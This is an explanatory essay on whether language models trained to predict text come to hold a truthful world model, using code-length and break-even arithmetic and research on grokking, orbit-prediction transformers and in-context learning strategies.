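# When a truthful world model is the cheaper way to predict text: data frequency, model capacity and rare facts

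## What does it mean to say that a truthful world model is the shorter description?

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing. They show it the beginning of a passage, have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word), and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability next time. The training text includes encyclopedias and railway timetables, but also rumours, outdated medicine, novels and honest mistakes. Nothing in the procedure marks a sentence as true or false, so a good prediction counts equally whether the text is a rumour or a timetable.

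One argument that a language model can be more truthful than its average source starts from the fact that predicting a text well and describing it briefly are the same task. There is one world but many ways of being wrong about it, so a single accurate account of the world might take up less room than a list of everything people get wrong. Training that rewards short descriptions would then favour the accurate account. In this argument, a truthful world model is one shared internal account of how things are, which the language model uses to predict text in many contexts. A context is a distinct question or situation whose answer the model must predict, so the same question asked a thousand times is still one context.

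### Prediction as code length

Suppose a sender wants to transmit a text in as few bits as possible, and sender and receiver have the same language model. Arithmetic coding, which Richard Pasco and Jorma Rissanen each described in 1976, turns the model's probabilities into a code. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1. For each token, the sender keeps a slice of the current interval, with a width proportional to the probability the model gave that token. After the last token, the sender transmits a binary number inside the remaining slice. Likely tokens leave a wide slice, which takes few binary digits to locate, and each halving of the width adds about one more digit.

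A token with probability p therefore takes −log₂ p bits to record. Say the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 1/2 and "Sydney" a probability of 1/128. Recording the next word takes 1 bit if it is "Canberra", but 7 bits if the writer made the common mistake and put "Sydney", because 128 is 2⁷.

By the standard formula, given in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026), the code length of a whole text is approximately the sum, over all tokens, of −log₂ of the probability that the model assigned to each token given the ones before it. The rounding is negligible, because by the formula in *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues, arithmetic coding exceeds the ideal length by at most one bit for the entire sequence, assuming perfectly precise arithmetic.

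The cross-entropy loss that developers minimise in training is this same sum divided by the number of tokens (usually with natural logarithms, which changes only the unit). So a model with a lower loss on a text can compress that text losslessly into fewer bits, as *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) reports that Delétang and colleagues paired the language models Llama 2 and Chinchilla with arithmetic coding and compressed both text and images significantly better than the best existing lossless compressors.

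### The cost of the model itself

That comparison assumes that the receiver already has the model, which is large. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters, which would fill 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. To find out which description of the data is shorter, we have to count the model's size as well.

The literature on minimum description length grew out of Rissanen's later work. In the simplest version of the principle, which Peter Grünwald's *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* calls "crude two-part", one chooses the model H that minimises L(H) + L(D | H). Here L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the model, and L(D | H) is the number needed to record the data D with the model's help.

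The description has two parts, the model and the data encoded with its help, and shortening one can lengthen the other. Take a list of 1,000 yes-or-no entries, of which 900 are "yes". Writing it out directly takes 1,000 bits. A model that states only "900 of these are yes" takes about 10 bits, and the list then takes another 469, an average of 0.469 bits per entry, for a total of 479. Putting the entire list into the model reduces the second part to zero but increases the first to 1,000 bits, so memorising saves nothing over writing the list out. If the "no" entries fell on exactly every tenth line, a rule of a few dozen bits would describe the whole list.

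Two complications arise when one carries this over to neural networks. The length of a model depends on the language in which one states it, and that is one reason why statisticians moved on from the crude version to refined ones. "The Earth is a rotating sphere" is short in English, but how much of a network's capacity it takes up is a separate and empirical matter. (Capacity is the amount of information about its training data that a model can hold.)

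The other complication, which matters more for the argument about truth, is that ordinary training minimises only the loss, which corresponds to L(D | H), and usually doesn't count the bits in the network's parameters. If a network had room for its entire training text, it could reduce the loss on that text by memorising everything, including the errors, so minimising the loss would not in itself favour a compact world model. The pressure towards brevity has to come from something else, such as a limit on capacity or a tendency of the training process to find simple solutions first. It can also come from having to predict text that the network has not yet seen. If a sender and receiver begin with the same untrained network and both update it after each passage, they never have to transmit any parameters, but the network's poor predictions on the early passages add bits to the message. A network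 that finds a general rule early makes poor predictions for a shorter time and so adds fewer bits.

### One reality plus deviations

A clear statement of the argument for truth appeared in the comments on a December 2023 forum post, *Discussion*, in which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) reported disappointing results with a method for finding out what a language model "knows" from its internal activity. One commenter thought the search was misconceived from the start. In this commenter's view, a model trained only to continue human writing contains only simulations of the people and processes that produce such writing. The nearest thing to knowledge in it would be a kind of averaged human opinion, which the model adjusts to fit whoever is speaking. The commenter doubted that a model could do better when its only access to the facts is through text.

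A second commenter replied with a story. A mother bakes cookies, and her children all say they want to eat the cookies in the kitchen, not knowing that their father has already eaten them. The model must then predict what follows "The children walk into the kitchen and find". Every child believes there are cookies, so an average of their opinions predicts cookies, but the story continues with "nothing". A model that tracks only the children's beliefs might give "nothing" a probability of 1/128 and need 7 bits to encode it, while a model that also tracks the state of the kitchen might need 1 bit or less. The second model also needs to track the children's false belief, because it predicts what they say on the way to the kitchen.

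The same commenter then argued that it is simpler for a model to keep one reality and record everything else as small departures from it. A model could in principle learn a separate reality for each story, each speaker and each level of a story within a story, but it would have to learn each one from scratch. Even a fantasy novel, where water is still wet and fire still burns, breaks rather few of the real world's rules. If an account of the world takes W bits and N sources each differ from it a little, separate accounts take about N × W bits, while a shared account takes W bits plus the bits needed to record the N small differences.

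The first commenter accepted most of this and replaced the word "averaged" with something closer to Bayesian inference, in which a large enough model could work out an aspect of the world that helps it predict text, even if no human had already done so. The commenter still did not expect a model to store the elements that correspond to reality in a recognisably different way from those that correspond to widely shared ideas, such as Catholic theology or vampire lore.

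The reply about cookies seems right for that story, where readers learn from the text itself that the father ate the cookies and then see the consequence. Many real errors are never followed by text that exposes them. The economy argument shows that a shared base shortens the description, but not that the base is true. Suppose each entry in the list of 1,000 is one writer's answer to the same question, with 900 writers right and 100 wrong. Given that split, the answers take 469 bits to encode. They would still take 469 bits if 900 were wrong and 100 right, so code length on a single question doesn't depend on which answer is true.

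Any advantage a truthful world model has in description length comes from the connections between different questions. The shape of the Earth bears on flight times, time zones, eclipse dates and the length of winter days. Most people who write about these topics aren't expressing an opinion about the Earth's shape, but modeling it as a rotating sphere helps predict what they write. A model built around a flat Earth would need a separate correction for each topic. The spherical model can cover the writings of people who believe in a flat Earth by adding a relatively short note that these speakers hold that view and argue from it. The compression argument is strongest in cases like this, where the true account helps predict text on many other subjects and the false belief is mostly useful for predicting text by people who hold it.

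Fictional rules can have the same advantage as true facts. Vampire lore's few rules about garlic, sunlight and mirrors help to predict thousands of novels and films, so a good predictor will keep them for the same reason that it keeps facts about geography.

### Rules and arbitrary facts

The argument treats two kinds of truth very differently. Some truths are regularities, which means that one rule can predict many of them. Anyone who can add can work out the sum of two numbers that nobody has ever written down together. Similarly, once we know that the integers form a group under addition, everything already proved about groups in general applies to them without a separate proof.

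Other truths are arbitrary facts, such as a person's date of birth, which no rule can produce. A century has about 36,500 days, so specifying one takes about 15 bits, and specifying birth dates for a million people takes about 15 million bits. Partial regularities can reduce this figure (a first name hints at the decade) but cannot eliminate it. A list of a million wrong dates would be just as long. Being truthful doesn't shorten the model here because it must store such facts one by one, and what it stores depends on what the texts contain and how often. The argument that a truthful model is shorter therefore applies well to regularities such as the boiling point of water at altitude, but very little to arbitrary facts such as a minor composer's birthday.

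Errors divide in a similar way, into random and coherent ones. A pupil who guesses at subtraction makes random errors, which nobody can predict from the question. Another pupil, who always takes the smaller digit from the larger one in each column, makes coherent errors, such as answering 26 for 52 minus 38, where the right answer is 14. One wrong rule generates all of this pupil's errors, and that rule is no longer than the correct one.

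### Holding a truthful model and saying true things

Suppose a model contains an accurate account of subtraction and has read half a page of the second pupil's homework. The best prediction for the next answer is the wrong answer the pupil would give. The training objective rewards this prediction, and a model that predicted the correct answer instead would have a higher loss.

The same holds where nothing in the text reveals which writers are mistaken. With 900 right and 100 wrong answers, the shortest encoding comes from giving the true answer a probability of exactly 0.9, which takes the 469 bits given earlier. A model that gives it 0.99 needs about 677 bits, since each error now takes 6.6 bits. A model that is certain of the truth cannot encode even the first error, because it has given that error a probability of zero. The shortest encoding therefore comes from what researchers call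 frequency matching, in which the model gives each answer the probability with which it appeared in training, whether or not it is true. If a user draws answers at random from such a model, about one in ten is false. Always taking the most probable answer avoids these errors, but only because most of the writers happened to be right.

The best description of human text therefore still includes the errors, as deviations from a truthful account. That account may make everything people say, true or false, easier to predict, but getting the model to answer from it takes a further step, through the wording of the question or additional training. The account is also hard to find in the model's internal activity. Farquhar and colleagues examined a method that searches this activity for a feature that takes opposite values for a statement and its negation, in the hope that this feature is the model's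 own judgement of truth. The method tended to pick out whichever feature was most prominent. When the researchers appended the word "banana" to half of their examples and "shed" to the other half, it often learned to detect which word had been added.

### What the argument needs

Even as a claim about what a model holds, the argument depends on the data and the model's capacity. A general account of the world adds to the length of the description, and it shortens the total only if it applies in enough different contexts. With fewer contexts, storing the answers separately is shorter, and further repeats of the same question don't change that. The model also needs enough capacity to hold the general account alongside all the arbitrary facts that compete for space. However, the case of complete memorisation suggests that unlimited capacity would weaken the pressure to find a general account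 at all.

Training can find the true rule and distinguish it from competing rules only if there is enough text on the topic or on connected topics. If the only three pages written about a village repeat the same mistake about its founding, and nothing else in the training text depends on the facts of its founding, then the mistake is the best prediction.

Finally, the errors must be harder to predict than the truth. Scattered mistakes take extra bits to encode each time they occur, so a model saves many bits by learning a rule for the correct answers and treating the rest as noise. If a mistake follows a rule as short as the true one, as the pupil's method of subtraction does, favoring the truth saves no bits. Experiments that train models on contradictory text can test whether the preference for truth disappears in that case.

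## How many contexts must a general model cover before it is cheaper than stored answers?

Suppose the training text contains many questions of one kind, such as when the sun sets in a given town on a given date. A language model could store a separate answer for each context, without a rule that would produce it. Or it could keep a general model, in this case some astronomy and a way of applying it to a town's position on the globe, and derive the answers from that. The description of the stored answers is short when there are few questions, but every new question lengthens it. The description of the general model is long at the start and grows little afterwards. The two are equally long at some number of contexts, called the break-even point, and above it the general model is shorter.

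### Calculating the break-even point

Let h be the number of bits needed to store one answer. If the answer is one of 128 equally likely times, h = log₂ 128 = 7. Storing n answers takes n × h bits.

Let G be the number of bits it takes to state the general model. The model won't be perfect, since a town behind a mountain loses the sun early, so some answers need a correction. Let e be the average cost of these corrections per context. The general model then takes G + n × e bits in total, which is less than n × h when

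n > G / (h − e).

As an illustration (nobody has measured these figures), suppose the general model takes G = 10,000 bits, each stored answer takes h = 7 bits, and corrections to the general model take e = 0.5 bits per context. Corrections take roughly that much if the astronomy gives the wrong answer in just under 4% of contexts, with about 0.23 bits per context to mark the exceptions and 0.27 to store their answers. The break-even point is 10,000 / (7 − 0.5), or about 1,538 contexts. With 1,000 contexts, stored answers take 7,000 bits and the general model takes 10,500, including corrections. With 2,000 contexts, stored answers take 14,000 bits and the general model takes 11,000.

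With 100,000 contexts, stored answers take 700,000 bits and the general model takes only 60,000, a sixth of which is G. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains that in two-part descriptions like this one, the length of the encoded data usually grows in proportion to the amount of data, so the fixed number of bits needed to name the model eventually becomes negligible by comparison.

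More data doesn't help much if e is close to h. A 10,000-bit rule that shortens each answer from 7 bits to 6.9 must cover 100,000 contexts before it saves as many bits as it takes up, and a rule that doesn't shorten answers never does. For arbitrary facts, e is close to h. Suppose a table of first names narrows a person's date of birth from a century to thirty years. That saves about 1.7 of the roughly 15 bits in the date. A 20,000-bit table would save as many bits as it takes up after about 11,500 people, but each person's date would still take more than 13 bits.

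The formula compares a general model with stored answers, but a rough rule often takes fewer bits than storage. An accurate model has to beat that rule too, even if the rule is often wrong. For example, suppose the rule that the sun sets later in summer and earlier in winter takes 3,000 bits and leaves 2 bits per context to correct. Above 600 contexts, it takes fewer total bits than stored answers. The full astronomical model takes fewer bits than the rule only above (10,000 − 3,000) / (2 − 0.5), or about 4,667 contexts, which is three times the original break-even point.

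Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, write the total description length in the same form, as a fixed length for the model plus N times a length per example. One of their examples is sorting photographs of birds into waterbirds and land birds. Water in the background is a simple clue, but it fails when a duck is standing in a field. The bird's own features, such as its beak and feet, are more reliable but harder to learn. Using the background gives the shorter total description until there are enough photographs for the reliability of the bird's features to make up for the longer model they require. In their account, memorising is the rational choice when there are too few examples for any rule to shorten the total. The small image networks they trained switched from one kind of clue to another at roughly the dataset sizes that the calculation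 predicts.

### What determines the size of G

We can't directly count the bits that a network devotes to sunsets, because the same parameters serve many purposes. But we can measure G indirectly with a prequential code, in which a sender and a receiver train identical networks as the answers arrive. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines the code's regret as the number of bits the sender actually sent, minus the number the fully trained network would have needed for the same answers. The receiver ends up with the trained network as well as the answers, so we can treat the extra bits as the size of the model.

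Suppose a network predicts sunset times at chance, using 7 bits for each, until it has seen 1,538 of them. It then suddenly learns the rule and needs only 0.5 bits for each. It has used 6.5 extra bits on each of the 1,538 answers, or about 10,000 bits in total, which is the G of the example. A network that improves gradually has the same G if its excess bits per answer fall linearly to zero over about 3,077 answers. Marty and colleagues also use this method to estimate how many bits a model requires, so for them a simple rule is one that a network learns from few examples.

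If G measures how many bits the network must learn, it depends on what the network has already learned. A network that has learned the shape of the Earth and the calendar from other texts needs only the part specific to sunsets. If that part takes 500 bits, the break-even point falls from 1,538 contexts to 77. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining on varied data helps partly because the network has already learned some of the structure that a new task requires. I think this is the feature of the calculation that most favours a truthful world model. Its first few applications may not save as many bits as it took to learn, but each later subject that draws on the same facts needs fewer contexts to break even.

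### New contexts and repeats of old ones

A fact can be frequent because many different questions depend on it, which favours a general model, or because the same question keeps coming up, which favours storing the answer.

Storing an answer takes h bits once and saves h bits each time the answer appears. If it appears m times, the net saving is (m − 1) × h bits. With h = 7, storing an answer that appears ten times saves 63 bits, and storing one that appears once saves nothing.

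Now suppose that 154 sunset questions appear ten times each. That makes 1,540 appearances, just above the break-even figure of 1,538, but storing the answers takes only 1,078 bits because there are only 154 contexts. The general model takes more than 10,000 bits. If all 1,540 appearances had been different questions, the general model would have taken slightly fewer bits than stored answers.

Repeated contexts can put a general model at a disadvantage if it has no stored corrections. Each time the town behind the mountain comes up, the astronomy gives the wrong time and the text needs the same correction. The total is then G + n × m × e, so the model has a lower total than stored answers only when n × (h − m × e) exceeds G. With ten appearances per context, h − m × e falls from 6.5 to 2, and the break-even point rises to 5,000 contexts. With fourteen appearances, h − m × e is zero, so the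 model can't have the lower total however many contexts it covers.

Storing each correction once, next to the general model, fixes this. The total is again G + n × e, and the break-even point is again 1,538 contexts, however often each one appears. The totals below, in bits, are for contexts that each appear ten times.

| Contexts | Stored answers | General model without stored corrections | General model with stored corrections |
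|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7,000 | 15,000 | 10,500 |
| 2,000 | 14,000 | 20,000 | 11,000 |
| 6,000 | 42,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 |

The shortest description of a large and repetitive body of text is therefore a mixture, with a rule for the regular cases and memory for the frequent exceptions. (A real network has limited room, so it may not be able to keep every answer that would repay its cost.)

### Adding errors to the texts

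So far every text has given the right sunset time. Now suppose 10% of texts give a wrong one, which varies unpredictably from text to text among 16 equally likely wrong times. Recording whether a text is right takes about 0.47 bits on average. Recording which wrong time it gives takes 4 bits for a tenth of the texts, or 0.4 bits averaged over all texts. The errors therefore add about 0.87 bits per text.

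The errors add the same number of bits whether the right answer is stored or worked out from astronomy. With 2,000 contexts and ten texts on each, they add about 17,400 bits, which is more than the whole general model takes. Because this is added to both descriptions, the general model is still 3,000 bits shorter and the break-even point doesn't move.

When each question has only one text, there is no reason to store the right answer separately from what the text says. Recording the text takes 7 bits whether or not the writer was correct, while the general model needs 0.5 bits plus another 0.87 to allow for random errors. These errors raise the break-even point somewhat, to about 1,780 contexts.

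Coherent errors can take fewer bits to encode than random ones. Suppose the wrong times all come from writers who forget that clocks go forward in summer, so every wrong time is one hour early. A model that already encodes the astronomy can predict these times with one short additional rule, "subtract an hour". The rule saves the 0.4 bits per text otherwise needed to specify which wrong time appears. If storing the rule takes 50 bits, the savings equal that after 125 texts.

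The model must still use 0.47 bits per text to record which texts contain the mistake, unless something in the text indicates it. For example, the mistaken writers might all cite one almanac. If learning to recognise the almanac takes another 200 bits, it saves nearly all of the 0.47 bits on each later text, and so makes up for the 200 bits after about 430 texts. Marty and colleagues describe this more generally. With enough data, the shortest description starts to include clues about which source an example came from, as well as the features that hold everywhere.

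Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, lists what a description must include when each problem in a set appears with both a correct answer and a wrong one: the correct theory, the wrong theory, a record of which theory produced each answer, and whatever the theories leave unexplained. If the errors are random, the wrong "theory" is just a separate answer for every problem. If the errors follow a rule about as short as the correct one, and both kinds of answer are equally common, a preference for shorter descriptions doesn't favour either theory.

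The accounting also predicts that several wrong rules, with a random choice among them, should take more bits to encode than one wrong rule. Choosing among 16 rules takes 4 bits per wrong answer, the same as choosing among 16 random errors, and the rules themselves must also be stored. Krestnikov presents this accounting as an idealisation. His experiments did not confirm the prediction about several rules, and he now treats compression as a motivation for the work, not as a mechanism he has measured.

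A mistake can also be worth storing because people repeat it. Suppose twenty texts give the year a bridge opened, out of 128 possible years. Fifteen copy the same wrong year, and five give the right one. Storing both years takes 14 bits, and recording which one each text uses takes about 16 more, for a total of about 30. Recording the year separately for each text would take 140 bits. Storing either year saves bits, but storing the wrong one saves more because more texts use it. If only one of the twenty texts had the right year, storing it would save nothing.

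No rule predicts the year a bridge opened, so the shortest description stores the true year only if it appears often enough. Astronomy does predict sunset times, so it gives the right answer for a town even if every text about that town is wrong. But the shortest description treats common errors and real exceptions alike. If a wrong time appears often enough, it is stored as a correction, just as the early sunset behind the mountain is.

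### A patchwork of local models

A language model could have many small models, each for its own group of contexts, as a middle option between one general model and a list of answers. One might cover sunsets, another flight times and another tides, with no shared account of the Earth.

Suppose each field has 100 contexts, and a local model for one field takes 300 bits plus 0.5 bits per context for corrections. It takes fewer bits than stored answers once it covers about 46 contexts. For all 100, it takes 350 bits, while stored answers take 700. Now suppose a single shared model takes 10,000 bits plus the same 0.5 bits per context. It takes fewer bits than separate local models only when there are at least 34 fields, or about 3,400 contexts. That is more than twice as many contexts as it needs to improve on stored answers.

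A shared model usually needs some extra information for each field. For example, calculating a flight time takes more than knowing that the Earth is round. If this extra information takes 100 bits per field, the shared model saves only 200 bits per field compared with the patchwork, so it must cover more than 50 fields to use fewer bits overall. This is the break-even formula with fields in place of contexts.

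Questions that cross fields favor a shared model over a patchwork of separate ones. Whether a flight will land before dark depends on both flight times and sunsets, and two separate models might not fit together well enough to answer it. Twenty fields form 190 pairs, and a patchwork may need extra rules or stored answers for each pair that people write about. A shared model can often derive these answers from what it already contains.

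A shared model may never replace a local model in a field that the local model fits better. If the local model leaves 0.3 bits per context to encode and the shared model leaves 0.5, the local model saves 0.2 bits per context, which offsets the 300 bits needed to describe it once the field has 1,500 contexts. With more contexts than that, the shortest description includes the local model even if it already includes the shared model for other reasons.

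David Manheim's essay *LLMs Don't Have a Coherent Model of the World* argues that language models are patchworks. He accepts that they contain implicit models of many subjects, but he doesn't think one model for everything would be useful. Reading reviews is a more sensible way to choose a restaurant than simulating the customers and the kitchen at the level of quantum physics, even if the simulation is possible in principle. Likewise, a biologist thinking about hormones uses rules of thumb about hormones and not the underlying chemistry. Code length doesn't reflect this advantage of simpler models, because it measures a model's size and not the time it takes to run.

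Manheim objects to how language models switch between models of the world. People mostly know which of their models they are using and can discuss fiction as fiction, but he thinks a language model switches like an improvising actor who takes up whatever role the conversation suggests. His example is a question about the kinetic energy of a bludger, a ball from the Harry Potter books. He doubts that the model has a clear boundary between physics and fantasy. A commenter pointed out that the answer in Manheim's screenshot placed bludgers "in the Harry Potter universe", and that a physicist might have answered similarly. The commenter blamed false answers on training with human ratings, which can reward attempting an answer over admitting ignorance. Manheim replied that he meant the world model is "a bunch of fragments", not that there is none.

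The commenter seems right about the bludger, and the examples come from GPT-2 and GPT-3.5, which are now very old. The broader claim is harder to dismiss, because the training objective penalises fragments only when they make predictions worse. If two local models contradict each other on some point, but no text ever involves both, joining them saves no bits.

Networks trained on a single subject provide more controlled evidence. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on simulated planetary orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law its answers implied. Five different samples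 of solar systems produced five different laws, all nonsensical, and three of them left out the distance between the planet and its sun. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities yielded Newton's law every time. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the transformer had "piecemeal heuristics rather than a compact world model".

That result may be due as much to the experiment's design as to transformers. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which positions were close together. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used continuous coordinates instead and added noise to the training inputs to keep small errors from accumulating. Their network learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. When they also restricted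 it to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newtonian forces.

Liu and colleagues reduced G in the break-even formula by choosing a network in which the compact model was easier to learn. Their result also shows that a general model need not be the deepest one. Kepler's ellipses are a single rule for every planet, and if the text is only about orbits, Newton's law may save little beyond what Kepler's rule saves. A law of gravity becomes more useful when the text also covers tides, falling objects and rockets.

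Experiments by Vafa and colleagues with the board game Othello point to the same conclusion. They trained networks on lists of moves and then had them reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong, but it frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks had recovered enough of the board to predict which moves were legal, and in games with random legal moves, more detail would not improve the next prediction.

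In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) call a model that works only in some situations a local world model. They speculate that this is the most researchers can hope to find in general-purpose systems, and they think many networks combine a world model with miscellaneous rules of thumb. Such combinations are to be expected, because sharing is more efficient where many fields depend on the same facts, while local rules are more efficient where a field is isolated or has enough text to justify a specialised model.

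Whether a language model holds the truth about a subject depends a good deal on whether a patchwork of local models or one shared model covers it. Suppose all the texts in one field of 100 contexts follow the same mistaken rule. In a patchwork, the local model for that field takes 300 bits whether its rule is true or false, so the mistaken rule needs no extra bits, and the true rule would predict the texts badly. If a shared model already covers the field, the mistaken rule adds up to 300 bits. Adding it would still save bits, since correcting the 100 answers one by one takes about 700. But the language model would then have both the true account and the mistaken one, instead of only the mistaken one as in the patchwork.

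## Do neural networks switch from memorising to a general rule when the data call for it?

The break-even calculation compares the lengths of two finished descriptions, but training involves no such comparison, so experiments are needed to find out whether a network ends up with the shorter one. The small image networks of Marty and colleagues switched from one clue to another roughly where the calculation predicted. Other researchers have tested the idea on tasks simple enough to write down both the general rule and the memorised table in advance, then checked which one a network was using.

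### Grokking and the critical dataset size

In 2021, Power and colleagues trained small networks on part of an arithmetic table and tested them on the rest. The networks soon got every training question right but did badly on the test questions, as one would expect from memorisation. After much more training, they began to get the test questions right as well. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking.

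In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) studied this switch mainly with addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 is 7. There are 12,769 such sums. A network can memorise the answers to the sums in its training set or calculate them. Earlier work by Nanda and colleagues had shown that networks calculate the answers by turning each number into an angle, adding the angles with trigonometric identities and reading the answer from the resulting angle. This rule also gives the right answer for sums outside the training set.

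Varma and colleagues propose that a network develops both solutions as separate circuits (internal mechanisms that turn a question into an answer), learning the memorising circuit quickly and the trigonometric one slowly. In their account, which circuit the network ends up using depends on weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared parameters that developers add to the prediction loss. With this penalty, training minimises a total that has the same form as a two-part description, except that the size of the parameters replaces the number of bits needed to state the model.

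Prediction loss falls as correct answers become more confident, which usually takes larger parameters, while weight decay penalises large parameters. A circuit is efficient if it produces a confident answer with small parameters. Once an efficient trigonometric circuit has begun to form, training can lower the combined loss and weight penalty by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorising one, even though accuracy on the training questions is already perfect. Varma and colleagues tested this reasoning in a simulation where each circuit was a fixed table with an adjustable strength. Grokking appeared when the general circuit was more efficient but slower to learn. When they made the general circuit less efficient, it never grew. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the general one was at least as strong throughout, and generalisation was not delayed.

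The general circuit becomes more efficient than the memorising circuit as the training set grows. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters to store each additional sum, while the trigonometric circuit already gives the right answer without any increase. The break-even point, measured in parameter size, is the critical dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient.

To test this, the researchers needed networks that used only one of the circuits. They forced networks to memorise by making all the training answers random. To get rule-following networks, they trained on large datasets and kept only the networks in which more than 95% of the output followed the trigonometric pattern. At a given level of confidence, the memorising networks needed larger parameters when they had more sums to learn, while the rule-following networks needed parameters of the same size whatever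 the dataset. However, the results varied a lot between runs, and some memorising networks were more efficient than some rule-following ones.

The theory also made a previously untested prediction: a network that has already grokked should lose the general rule if it is trained further on a small enough subset of the same sums. The subset contains no new or contradictory information, but below the critical size, memorising it takes smaller weights than computing the rule. Varma and colleagues confirmed the prediction and called the effect ungrokking. As the subset shrank, final test accuracy fell from high to almost zero over a narrow range of sizes. That range was the same for every strength of weight decay they tested, as the theory requires, because a stronger penalty affects the memorising circuit and the general circuit alike. They also found ungrokking in other modular arithmetic and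 symmetric group tasks.

Near the critical size, a network might also end up with a mixture of the two circuits and answer only some of the test questions correctly. The theory permits this "semi-grokking" but doesn't require it. Of 200 runs with training sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, at least six clearly ended this way, one of them with 83% test accuracy. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the data before generalising fully.

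The critical size is less definite than its name suggests. One network trained from scratch on about 2,000 sums reached about 70% test accuracy. Networks that started with the rule and were losing it reached the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000 sums, although the break-even point in bits would be the same for both. Varma and colleagues concluded that the critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

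### Three tasks with a known general rule

Predicting ordinary text more often requires a model to infer the kind of situation from what it has read so far than to recall a single answer, such as a stored sum. Adjusting predictions in this way, without changing the model's parameters, is called in-context learning. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, studied it in small transformers with three artificial problems. For each problem, they drew D tasks at random from a broad distribution, fixed them, and trained a network on sequences built from them. Each sequence comes from a single task in the first two problems and combines several tasks in the third, classification. They call D, which ranged from 4 to 4,096, the task diversity, and it corresponds to the number of contexts. More training produces more sequences but no new tasks.

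In the balls-and-urns problem, a task is an urn with its own mixture of, say, eight colours. The network receives a series of draws from one urn and predicts the next colour. In linear regression, a task is a hidden list of weights. The network receives pairs of inputs and outputs, where each output is a weighted sum of the input numbers plus a little noise, and predicts the output for a new input. In the classification problem, a task is an item with a label of 0 or 1. The network receives noisy copies of several items with their labels, then another noisy copy of one of those items, and predicts its label.

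Each problem has two ideal strategies. The memorising predictor infers which of the D training tasks probably applies and predicts accordingly. The generalising predictor uses only the broad distribution from which the tasks came. Suppose 6 of the first 20 balls are red. The generalising predictor adds one to the count of each of the eight colours and gives red a probability of 7/28, or 25%. If there were only four urns in training, and only one of them, with 30% red balls, could plausibly have produced these draws, the memorising predictor gives red a probability of 30%, which is exactly right. Given an urn from outside the training set, it would still treat the draws as if they came from one of the four.

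For regression, the memorising predictor averages the D known lists of weights, with lists that better fit the pairs so far counting for more. The generalising predictor uses ridge regression to estimate the weights from those pairs. For classification, the memorising predictor looks the item up in a store of all D items, while the generalising predictor compares it with the labelled items in the sequence.

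Wurgaft and colleagues compared each network's predictions with those of the memorising and generalising strategies at many points in training. Apart from a short initial period and a narrow transition zone, the networks behaved much like one or the other. For a fixed amount of training, raising D moved them from memorising to generalising, as expected from the break-even calculation. But with D fixed at an intermediate value, more training moved them from generalising to memorising.

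### The trade-off between loss and complexity

Both movements follow from one formula, which gives the log-odds that the network memorises:

η(N, D) = γ N^(1−α) ΔL(D) − ΔK(D)^β

A positive η favours memorising. The predicted output is a weighted average of the two strategies' outputs, with a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−η)) on memorising. This weight is 50% when η is 0 and about 95% when η is 3.

ΔL(D) is the average loss of the generalising predictor on the training tasks minus the average loss of the memorising one. It measures how much memorising the tasks shortens the code per unit of data. This gain is considerable with four urns but shrinks with thousands, because the urns then lie so close together that memorising them helps little.

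N is the amount of training, and γN^(1−α) is the amount of evidence the network has effectively taken in. An ideal learner would fully use every sequence, so its evidence would grow in proportion to N. A real network's loss falls more and more slowly during training, and Wurgaft and colleagues model this by having the evidence grow as a lower power of N. The parameter α sets how far the exponent falls below 1, and γ sets the scale.

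The last term, (K_M^β − K_G^β) ln 2, is the extra complexity of memorising, with the factor ln 2 converting bits into the units of the loss. K_M and K_G are the lengths in bits of the shortest programs that carry out the memorising and generalising strategies. The memorising program has to include a table of all D tasks, so it grows with D, while the generalising program stays the same length. The exponent β allows for the difference between the length of a program and how hard it is for a transformer to implement. The term rests on the assumption that simpler strategies are more likely before any training, with a probability proportional to 2^(−K^β). If β is 1, each additional bit halves the probability.

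With α = 0 and β = γ = 1, the formula simply compares the lengths of two-part descriptions. Memorising gives the shorter description when it saves more bits on the data than its table takes up. The fitted values of α, β and γ describe how a trained network departs from that comparison.

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted these three numbers to 80% of the combinations of N and D and used the rest as a check. The formula then predicted the transformers' outputs without access to their weights. Across 72 sets of results, with varying network width, sequence length and task dimension, the mean R² (the share of variance explained) was 0.97 for linear regression, the mean agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the mean rank correlation was 0.97 for balls and urns. Those are very good fits for three parameters, but they cover only sequences from the training tasks, and only problems in which two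 strategies account for nearly everything a network does.

### When memorisation displaces the general rule

A network can drift from generalising to memorising as training continues, so more training does not necessarily make a general model more secure. Researchers call this transient generalisation, and several earlier experiments had found it. In the formula, it happens because N grows during training. When N is small, the complexity term dominates and the simpler strategy, generalising, prevails. But memorising nearly always has the lower loss on the training tasks, so the evidence for it accumulates until it outweighs the complexity penalty for storing the table.

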